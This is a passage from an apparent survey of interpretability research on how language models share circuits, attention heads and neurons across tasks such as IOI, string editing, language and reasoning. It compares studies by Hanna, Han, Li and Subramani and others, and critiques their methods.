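| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit is a useful control. It had 26 heads, more than any of the sequence circuits, and every MLP block, but it still failed on all three tasks, so keeping a large part of the model is evidently not enough.

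Transfer between sequence tasks is asymmetric. Thirteen of the numerals circuit's 14 heads are among the 19 in the number-words circuit. The number-words circuit therefore handles numerals well, but the numerals circuit recovers only about half of the performance on number words. The heads in the numerals and months circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.42, but the numerals circuit does well on months while the months circuit does poorly on numerals.

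Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a larger model with 1,024 heads, and tested whether arithmetic also depends on them. When they disabled any one of the sequence circuits, each with about 80 to 90 heads, the model failed on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions when they disabled 100 random heads. They concluded that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits.

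That conclusion requires a control task unrelated to numbers or sequences, and the experiment had none. The random sets also excluded the 16 heads common to all three circuits, which are the most likely to be general-purpose. A smaller test is more convincing. Disabling three important heads made the model answer 37% of questions like "Which month comes nine months after August?" incorrectly, compared with 13% for random sets of three heads. But the test had only 43 questions, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

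### Editing strings

With natural language, researchers have to guess which steps two tasks share. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided some of this guesswork by training a small model, with 58 million weights, on ten string operations whose relationships are known. Six of them edit a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
| --- | --- |
| Copy | A B C D |
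| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them. The researchers compared units far smaller than heads, each a single number in the output of an attention or MLP block. For each operation, they trained a mask to keep as few of these numbers as possible while reproducing the model's output. The resulting circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the numbers.

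Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange the string, had indices of 0.36–0.42 with one another. Each kept about 16% of the units, so the index expected by chance was only 0.09. The highest index, 0.46, was between the circuits for the two operations that join strings, but those circuits were so large that the index expected by chance was 0.22.

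The method of disabling units affected the circuits even more than the task did. Mondorf and colleagues found one set of circuits by replacing disabled units with their average values, and another by setting them to zero. The two copy circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.19, whereas the copy and swap circuits found with averages had an index of 0.37. Random variation in training the masks doesn't seem to explain the low overlap between the copy circuits, since repeated runs with the same method converged on the same circuit.

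Cross-task tests showed more clearly which operations contain others. The echo circuit copied 83% of strings correctly and the repeat circuit 90%, which makes sense because both operations begin by copying. The copy circuit got none right on echo or repeat. The reverse, swap and shift circuits transferred poorly to one another's tasks despite their high overlap. The swap circuit reversed 27% of strings correctly, and no other pairing among the three exceeded 7%.

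An average over the whole output can hide such failures. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness, where 1 means its output probabilities match the full model's exactly. But swapping changes only the first and last items, so copying gets everything in between right. On the positions where the correct answers for copying and swapping differ, the copy circuit scored 0.01.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that was in either one. The repeat circuit alone got 6% of echo strings right and the reverse circuit got none, but together they got 78%. Combining the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shift, compared with 7% for swap alone and 0% for reverse alone. The combined circuits often did worse on the original tasks. Adding the repeat circuit to the reverse circuit, for example, cut accuracy on reverse from 96% to 10%.

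The researchers take these results as a sign of some modularity. A simpler explanation is that a combined circuit restores more of the model. The repeat and reverse circuits together keep about 28% of the units, nearly twice as many as the circuit found for echo itself. Adding an equal number of random units to the repeat circuit would help distinguish the two explanations.

### One task, two kinds of prompt

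A user can ask for Japan's capital with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples, by listing other countries and their capitals before "Japan:". If a model has one mechanism for this task, it should use the same attention heads for both prompts.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* examines this by decoding each head's output into words. Some heads, called lexical task heads, produce words that describe the task, such as "cities". Others, called retrieval heads, produce the answer, such as "Tokyo". Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both kinds of prompt. The study also reports sharing among retrieval heads but gives no average.

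Interventions support the idea that the shared heads have the same function whether a prompt gives instructions or examples. The researchers averaged the lexical task heads' activations over prompts of one kind and inserted them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects on accuracy. Activations from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not work as well, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. Strengthening the lexical task heads also led more retrieval heads to produce the right answer, much as adjusting the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium changed what the mover heads did.

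Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on similar models in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They ranked heads by how much inserting each one's activation into an uninformative prompt raised the probability of the right answer. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, though chance would give less than one.

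Both results can be right, because the studies selected different heads. The lexical study used one list of words per task for both kinds of prompt, and a head qualified if one of its top ten words was on the list for at least 10% of prompts. This favours heads that produce similar output in both settings. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, and the lexical study found that heads chosen that way were largely different from its own. Its lexical task heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so heads that differ between prompts could account for some of the rest.

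### Sharing one step of a task

Two tasks can also share one part of a circuit and little else. Merullo and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 Medium for completing sentences such as "The capital of France is". Only four of its 16 components (25%) were also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four were among its seven mover heads. The model looks up the capital using early MLP blocks that aren't part of the copying circuits, then uses some of the same heads to move the answer into place.

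*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies how models tend to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different types of relation found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included a common subset that also worked for other relations.

These cases support the view that tasks share components where they need the same step, but researchers chose most of the pairs because the tasks looked alike. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting. It found that symbolic and natural-language versions of a task shared some heads. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might have been weighing the evidence or just producing the answer.

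## Language tasks and reasoning tasks

Neuroscience offers a way to group tasks by the brain networks they use rather than by how alike they look. In the human brain, one network of regions handles language, and largely separate networks handle other kinds of thinking. To find the language network, neuroscientists scan people as they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for regions that respond more to the sentences. These regions respond about equally to grammar and word meaning but are not selective for arithmetic, music or computer code.

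Reasoning seems to be divided too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems. The Multiple Demand network supports formal reasoning such as maths and logic, the Theory of Mind network supports reasoning about what other people believe and feel, and the Intuitive Physics network supports predictions about how objects behave. Studies of people with language disorders also suggest that language and reasoning are separate. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* (2026) that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tasks that need logic.

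Neuroscientists still disagree about parts of this account. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites recent evidence that abstract formal reasoning has its own network, distinct from both the language network and the Multiple Demand network. Some researchers object that the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain scans.

In 2024, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied the division to language models. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, which means getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. Formal reasoning counts as functional competence. They suggested that models might reason better if the two kinds of competence had separate mechanisms, as in the brain. A standard transformer is not designed to separate them, so any separation would have to emerge during training.

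### Ten tasks compared by edges

Hanna and colleagues looked for such a separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, none of them instruction-tuned. They used five language tasks:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "heroine"
- choosing between "never" and "ever", where "ever" needs an earlier negative word
- naming a category, such as "flower" for roses
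- forming the singular or plural of an invented word, such as "trult"

The five functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, year completion, naming a country's capital, and entity tracking, which asks what a particular box contains, given a list of boxes and their contents. The researchers also reversed the capitals task, which gave them an eleventh circuit.

For each task and model, EAP-IG was used to find the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful. If language models were organised like the brain, the language circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional circuits.

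| Tasks compared | Median edge Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Language circuits overlapped little with functional circuits, but only slightly more with one another. Overlap was notably higher between the two capitals circuits, which had an index of 0.43, and among the circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking, which averaged 0.27. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, category naming joined those three functional tasks, and year completion joined three of the language tasks.

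Some of these figures are low partly because the circuits differ in size. The subject-verb circuit contains 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the Colored Objects circuit contains 3.00%, so their Jaccard index could not exceed about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit contains. Large circuits contained a high share of the edges in small ones regardless of the task, and functional circuits did not generally contain the language circuits.

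The functional tasks were all in English, so their circuits might have included some components for processing language. To check, the researchers added two tasks with no sentences, symbolic arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens, and ran them on Llama-3 8B. The circuits for these two tasks still had an average index of 0.09 with the language circuits, so English prompts don't seem to explain the overlap between language and functional tasks.

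Much of the overlap involves MLP blocks. Every circuit included every MLP block in the model, and nearly all the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at every depth. Removing this shared core cut each circuit to half its size or less, but the median Jaccard index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The removed material can't all have been edges common to every circuit, because if such edges made up at least half of each circuit, any two circuits would have an index of at least 0.33.

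### Why the circuits can separate without overlapping

On cross-task faithfulness, however, language and functional circuits both did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five language tasks fell into one group. IOI, Colored Objects, entity tracking and year completion formed another, and the two capitals tasks formed a third.

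Both results can hold because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends on what the edges do. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, which gives an index of 0.11. Each circuit can do part of the other's task if the shared edges include the ones that carry whether the subject noun is singular or plural. With the same overlap, each circuit will fail on the other's task if the shared edges only carry information that is the same for both possible answers.

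The gap in faithfulness is consistent but small. A median of 0.11 means that a typical language circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another language task. The clustering shows that language tasks have similar patterns of transfer, but it does not show that their circuits are interchangeable. A circuit can also gain faithfulness by leaving out components that work against the right answer, and a gain of this kind is weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

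The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger units (whole heads and MLP blocks) and smaller ones (the individual numbers in each component's output, which they call neurons). With both, the Jaccard indices still showed no sign of a common language region, but the language tasks clustered apart from all the functional tasks when compared by cross-task faithfulness. With whole components, for example, the circuits for subject-verb agreement and for "never" and "ever" did relatively well on pronouns and invented plurals. Hanna and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that language tasks share a set of mechanisms, although a given task may not need all of them.

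### Forty-six tasks compared by neuron

The brain has separate networks for different kinds of reasoning, but Hanna and colleagues treated all reasoning as one functional group. Han and colleagues tested the finer division on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer. In a physical task, a torch shines on charcoal or a steel blade, and the model has to predict whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social task, Ali has won or lost a competition, and the model has to predict how Ali feels.

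The researchers used six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights and kept only the pairs for which a model got both answers right. They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they took the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's total, or 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

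Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Every model showed this pattern. Random sets of neurons of this size would have an index of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Two tasks in the same domain, such as two social tasks, still have mostly different top neurons. The 12.9% figure corresponds to an overlap fraction of about 23%, and the 3.0% figure to about 6%. For sets of 1,311 neurons, two tasks in one domain would have about 300 neurons in common, and two tasks in different domains about 76.

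Han and colleagues then tested the sets by cross-ablation. They ran a target task while setting the top neurons from a different task to the values those neurons take on the target task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Jaccard index within domain | Jaccard index with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
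| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most clearly separate domain, since disabling the language neurons barely affected the reasoning tasks. The evidence for a social domain is much weaker. Social tasks overlapped more with one another than with other tasks, but the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

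Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations in the ablation experiment. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, and the within-domain Jaccard index would be about 11%.

The size of the losses also depends heavily on how the researchers disabled neurons. Replacing neurons' activations with values from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with this method but 8.0 points with average activations. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Losses within a domain still exceeded losses across domains under every method, so this pattern is more secure than the 25.9-point figure.

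Han and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. For this example, they zeroed a larger group of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the top 5% for each domain. Without its language neurons, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons instead led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the accuracy figures.

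### Clusters, wording and GPT-2

The averages above rely on domains that the researchers defined in advance. To see whether the same groups would emerge without those labels, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based on their overlaps. These groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

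Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain the clusters. For instance, social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity.

| Basis for clustering | Match with the four domains |
| --- | --- |
| Shared top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
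| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

None of these measures of prompt similarity recovered the domains nearly as well as the neurons did. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap in a regression that controlled for prompt similarity. The coefficient was 0.38 to 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with SBERT, a model trained to match human judgments of sentence similarity. Similar meaning therefore probably explains some of the overlap, but not all of it.

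The control also covers only the prompts. The answers to the arithmetic tasks are all numbers, and the answers to several social tasks are emotions. Neurons that help produce a particular type of answer could be important to many tasks in a domain even if the reasoning differs. Scoring neurons only at the last token, just before the answer, may make this more likely. Comparing tasks that need different reasoning but have the same possible answers would help rule out this explanation.

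Task format may also be one reason why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks put two solved examples before the question, compared with three of the nine social tasks.

Han and colleagues also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small as a check. GPT-2 got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3–9% on the three kinds of reasoning, where chance is 25%. It usually favoured the same answer for both prompts. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across domains, but the effect was much weaker than in the large models and mostly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks.

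Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks, and that the prompts alone don't produce it. Their comparison of GPT-2 with the other models supports the second point better than the first, because GPT-2 differs from them in size, training data and instruction tuning as well as ability. GPT-2 also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. Comparing checkpoints of one large model before and after it learns to solve the tasks would isolate the role of ability.

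### Why the two studies disagree

Hanna and colleagues found no common language region when they measured overlap. Han and colleagues, whose study differed in almost every respect, found that language was the most distinct of four domains.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 5 language, 5 functional | 8 language, 38 reasoning |
| Models | 2–8 billion weights, not instruction-tuned | 24–123 billion weights, instruction-tuned |
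| Unit | Edges between heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
| Set size | As many edges as 85% faithfulness requires | Top 0.1% |
| Jaccard index, two language tasks | 0.15 (median) | 0.099 (mean) |
| Jaccard index, language and other tasks | 0.11 (median) | 0.010 (mean) |
| Intervention | Keep one circuit and corrupt the rest | Disable one task's top neurons |

The overlap index among language tasks was, if anything, lower in Han and colleagues' study than in the other. The studies differ mainly in how much language tasks overlapped with other tasks. Among edges, this overlap was nearly as high as the overlap among language tasks, while among neurons it was a tenth as high. An explanation therefore has to account for why unrelated tasks overlapped so much more among edges than among neurons.

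The choice of unit is a strong candidate explanation. Two tasks can share an edge into an MLP block and still use different neurons inside it. This could happen often in Hanna and colleagues' study, because every circuit included every MLP block. Their finer-grained analysis doesn't settle whether it did, because its "neurons" are the numbers in a component's output, each of which combines contributions from thousands of the hidden units that Han and colleagues scored.

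Set size probably contributes as well. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance must contain most of what the task needs, including general-purpose edges. The top 0.1% of neurons may not be enough to perform the task, but Han and colleagues did not test this. These neurons may be the most task-specific part of a larger mechanism, and the gap between domains narrowed when the researchers included more neurons.

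Model size is a less convincing explanation. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did not rise steadily with size across Han and colleagues' six models. It was 3.5 in the smallest, 5.9 in one of the two models with 32 billion weights, and 4.3 in the largest. A threshold between 8 and 24 billion weights is possible, but lack of ability can't explain the low overlap among Hanna and colleagues' language tasks, since their models were at least 86% accurate on all of them.

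Much of the apparent conflict about reasoning comes from how the researchers grouped tasks. Hanna and colleagues' functional group mixed number comparison, factual recall and keeping track of people and objects, and they did not expect all of these to share a circuit. Han and colleagues had no domain for factual recall or situation tracking. The low overlap among Hanna and colleagues' functional tasks therefore doesn't contradict the separate domains in Han and colleagues' study.

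The choice of language tasks matters too. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. Each unit was a single number in a layer's output. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

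Agreement tasks, in which one word's form depends on another's, shared many of these units with each other. Two tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this hat", "these hats") had an average overlap fraction of 69%, and two subject-verb tasks had 40%. Tasks from different agreement categories shared 15–23%, but agreement tasks shared only 6–8% with tasks on other kinds of grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

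Chance variation can't explain such low figures. Two halves of the data for the same phenomenon gave sets that shared 63–95% of their units, so the method can detect overlap where it exists. However, the shared units may not be specific to grammar. Units that responded to a change of noun or verb, with the grammar left intact, had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, which is more than the agreement units shared with units for other kinds of grammar.

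Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap a study finds among language tasks can depend on how many of them involve agreement. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks involve it, including three on determiners and nouns. In Hanna and colleagues' study, only the tasks on subject-verb agreement and pronoun choice clearly do. Formal reasoning has the same problem, since nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic and some differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Close variants like these raise a domain's average overlap. But Han and colleagues report that maths and code share more neurons than maths and physical reasoning do, which suggests that close variants don't fully explain the overlap.

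The intervention results differ less than the overlap results. Language circuits transfer better to other language tasks than to functional tasks, and disabling language neurons hurts other language tasks far more than reasoning tasks. Running Han and colleagues' analysis on Hanna and colleagues' ten tasks, in the same small models, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the unit of analysis and how much from the tasks.

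Han and colleagues describe their result as a modular architecture that mirrors the human brain. The comparison is looser than this suggests, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The researchers assigned those tasks to networks based on what each network is thought to do. If formal reasoning has its own network outside the Multiple Demand system, the formal domain would still match a division in the brain, but not the one the researchers intended.

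### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker means beyond the literal words, involves both language and social reasoning. A listener who hears "Great, we'll be early" in a traffic jam has to recognise the irony. This seems to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Brain studies suggest that people use the Theory of Mind network for non-literal language.

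Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether language models also use common mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics. They first compared the accuracy of 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did better on one kind of task tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on two general language benchmarks did. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a correlation can't show that the mechanisms are the same.

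The researchers then looked inside 20 of the models. They adapted stories from brain-scanning experiments and used GPT-5 to write new versions. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where Tom will look first. A control story describes a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a person's belief.

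For each set of stories, Tsvilodub and colleagues selected the units (individual numbers in the layers' outputs) that differed most between the theory-of-mind and control stories, up to 1% of the total. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and reduced it more than zeroing the same number of units whose values were almost the same for both kinds of story.

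The difference from the control was small, however. In the researchers' statistical model, the average effect on pragmatics was 0.30, only 0.07 more than the control's. For theory of mind, the average effect was 0.25, or 0.06 more than the control's. Disabling units with no apparent link to theory of mind therefore did about three-quarters as much harm as disabling the selected ones.

The results also depended on the stories used to identify the units. Removing the units did clearly more damage than the control only when the stories were about false beliefs and desires, or about players' motives in economic games. This was not true of stories about irony and deception, although they are the closest to pragmatics. Removing the units identified with the game stories had by far the largest effect, but it also reduced accuracy on the general language benchmarks.

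Those benchmarks were meant to show that the selected units are specific to social reasoning. The average drop on them was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers had predicted a larger drop in pragmatics than on the benchmarks, but the drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger. The evidence for a common mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that the mechanism is specifically social.

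The units found with the false-belief and game stories may also contribute to entity tracking. In 13 of the models, removing them reduced accuracy on the boxes task, which tests entity tracking, about as much as on theory of mind and pragmatics. Accuracy on analogical reasoning fell less consistently. Following a story about Tom's keys requires keeping track of where the keys are as well as what Tom believes, so the common mechanism may partly track people and objects. That would fit Hanna and colleagues' finding that entity tracking shares edges with IOI and Colored Objects, neither of which requires reasoning about beliefs.

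## Six tasks compared by component, neuron and feature

The two studies of language and reasoning used different tasks, models, set sizes and units, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. Li and Subramani kept the tasks and models fixed and changed the unit. They found circuits made of whole components and circuits made of neurons, and tested whether each was consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of its task, and specific if those units matter more to that task than to others.

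The experiments used five small open models: Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were meant to be varied.

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the corrupted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | The whole sum |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and not false" | One "true" or "false" |
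| IOI | Name the person who receives something | The two names swap roles |
| CopyColors | Pick the lettered option that gives an object's colour | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer a simpler multiple-choice science question | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder one | The order of the options |

In the ARC tasks, the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same question and correct answer, and only the letter beside that answer changes. Components that recall the relevant science do much the same thing on both prompts, so their scores should be low. The ARC circuits therefore probably capture how a model gets from an answer to its letter, a step that CopyColors also requires despite its different subject.

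### From 1,000 examples to one circuit

For each task, Li and Subramani scored every unit separately on 1,000 examples. The top K% of units on example $i$ form that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit contains the units that recur often enough:

$$S_P = \{\,c : c \text{ is in at least a share } P \text{ of the circuits } C_1, \dots, C_n\,\}$$

The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 whole components, so each example's circuit has 70. Its task circuits are smaller, with 55 to 62 components, because some components rank in the top 10% on only a minority of examples.

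Reuse measures consistency. It is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If 56 of an example's 70 components belong to the task circuit, reuse for that example is 80%.

A circuit could be consistent and still not matter to the task, so the researchers also set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared the result with $R$, their matched random control:

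$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ disabled}) - \text{acc}(S_P \text{ disabled})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

For specificity, if $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task A loses when task B's circuit is disabled, then

$$\text{Specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the circuit for one of the other tasks lowers it by an average of 55. The gap is 5 points, so most of the damage is not specific to addition.

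### Consistent components, specific neurons

With EAP-IG as the scoring method, the two units gave nearly opposite results.

| Measure | Whole components | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean Jaccard index between tasks | 0.56 | 0.12 or less in every model |

On average, disabling another task's whole-component circuit damaged a task almost as much as disabling its own. Neuron circuits mattered far more to their own tasks than to other tasks, but they covered only a small part of what the model relied on for any one example.

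Neither whole-component circuits nor neuron circuits were always necessary. Boolean Logic had consistent whole-component circuits, but disabling them did little more harm than disabling the control. The neuron circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI also had low necessity. For the other tasks, the neuron circuits had low reuse but were usually more necessary than the whole-component ones.

The reuse figure may make neurons look less consistent than they are. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% is nearly 23,000 neurons per example. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. If most of the 23,000 hardly matter, reuse will be low even when the important neurons recur in every example. At K = 1%, reuse was still far lower for neurons than for whole components, but even this threshold includes about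 2,300 neurons per example.

The specificity results have a similar problem, because some of the difference between the units could reflect how much of the model each experiment removed. After the consensus rule, the neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B contain between 200 and 6,800 neurons, at most 3% of the total, while a whole-component circuit can contain more than 20 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, which makes the specificity gap close to zero whatever the circuit was for. The neuron gap did shrink when the circuits grew, to 18.1 points at K = 30%, but it remained much larger than the gap for whole components.

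The comparison also changes which part of the model is under study, because whole-component circuits include attention heads and neuron circuits contain only units inside MLP blocks. If two tasks use the same heads to copy a word, that overlap can't appear in the neuron circuits. Comparing MLP blocks alone with the neurons inside them would better isolate the effect of granularity.

### Overlap behind the averages

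Whole-component circuits overlap more in the two Gemma models than in the other three. The average sizes of the shared and unshared parts imply a Jaccard index of roughly 0.8 in the Gemma models and 0.35 to 0.45 in the others, so the average of 0.56 doesn't represent any of the five models well.

Gemma's high figure results largely from its architecture. Gemma-2-2B has 234 whole components, so K = 10% selects about 23 of them. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. A typical circuit contains about 22 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 22 drawn from 26 must share at least 18. Their Jaccard index is therefore at least 0.69, even if the tasks have nothing in common. In the Gemma models, Boolean Logic and IOI had identical circuits.

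This also undermines the control. Only about four MLP blocks lie outside a typical Gemma-2-2B circuit, so a control set drawn from those blocks can't match the circuit's 22. The Llama circuits have the same problem when they contain more than 20 of 28 blocks. Necessity is therefore hard to interpret for whole components, though the specificity gap doesn't depend on the control.

The overlap is less forced in Llama-3.2-3B. On average, two circuits share about 30 of their roughly 58 components, which gives an index of about 0.35, compared with about 0.04 by chance. Although nearly half of each circuit is different, disabling either one does similar damage.

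Neuron circuits vary much more in size, which lowers their Jaccard indices. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ARC Challenge circuit has 200 neurons and the CopyColors circuit has about 6,800, so their index can't exceed 0.03. On average, another task's circuit contains 37% of the ARC Challenge neurons, though ARC Easy probably accounts for about half of that overlap. Addition is more clearly separate from the other tasks. On average, another task's circuit contains 51 of its 916 neurons, or 6%.

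The two ARC tasks were the only pair whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially, with indices of 0.35 to 0.56 across the models. No other pair exceeded 0.19. This fits the finding by Han and colleagues that similar tasks share more top neurons than dissimilar ones, although six tasks are too few to reveal domains like theirs.

### The shared core and what is left over

If whole-component circuits share a general core, the useful information about a task might be in the components outside that core. To test this, Li and Subramani took each pair of circuits and separately disabled the shared core and the components specific to each task.

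For this experiment they raised P to 100%, so a component had to be in the top 10% on all 1,000 examples. They ran it only on whole components because the neuron circuits had almost no shared core left to test.

Disabling the shared core did the most damage. Disabling a task's specific components harmed the task no more than disabling a random set of the same size and type, so the components left after removing the core from a circuit generally aren't the task's own mechanism. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant to the task but not sufficient by themselves. Backup components elsewhere in the model could also hide their importance.

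Addition was the exception, since its specific components did more damage than the control. It was also the task whose whole-component circuit was specific in most models when K was only 1%. This may be because addition is the only one of the six tasks in which the model must compute an answer from an open-ended range. In the others, it chooses between two truth values or selects a name or letter from the prompt. Addition's corrupted prompts may also contribute, because they replace the entire problem, while those for the other tasks change one detail or rearrange the prompt. Testing addition with corrupted prompts that change only one digit would help separate the two explanations.

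### Seventeen components that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components at K = 10% and P = 50%. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. These 17 make up more than half of the components that an average pair of circuits shares.

Li and Subramani examined the three heads by running 16 prompts from each task and recording where each head attended from the last token. The heads turned out to behave differently:

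| Head | Start-of-text token | Body of the prompt | Tokens it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% | None in particular |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% | Answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% | Digits, truth values or names, depending on the task |

The layer 4 head attends mostly to the first token, as the inactive negative mover did on Colored Objects. Researchers call such a head an attention sink. It appears inactive despite its high score on every task. The head may be more active earlier in the prompt, which would raise its score because the score adds up contributions at all tokens.

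The layer 15 head seems to pick out whatever content the current task depends on. It sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean Logic and 47% to the names in IOI. Only about one head in a thousand attends more to the body of the prompt than this one does. This looks like a general way of fetching information that a model could well reuse for many unrelated tasks.

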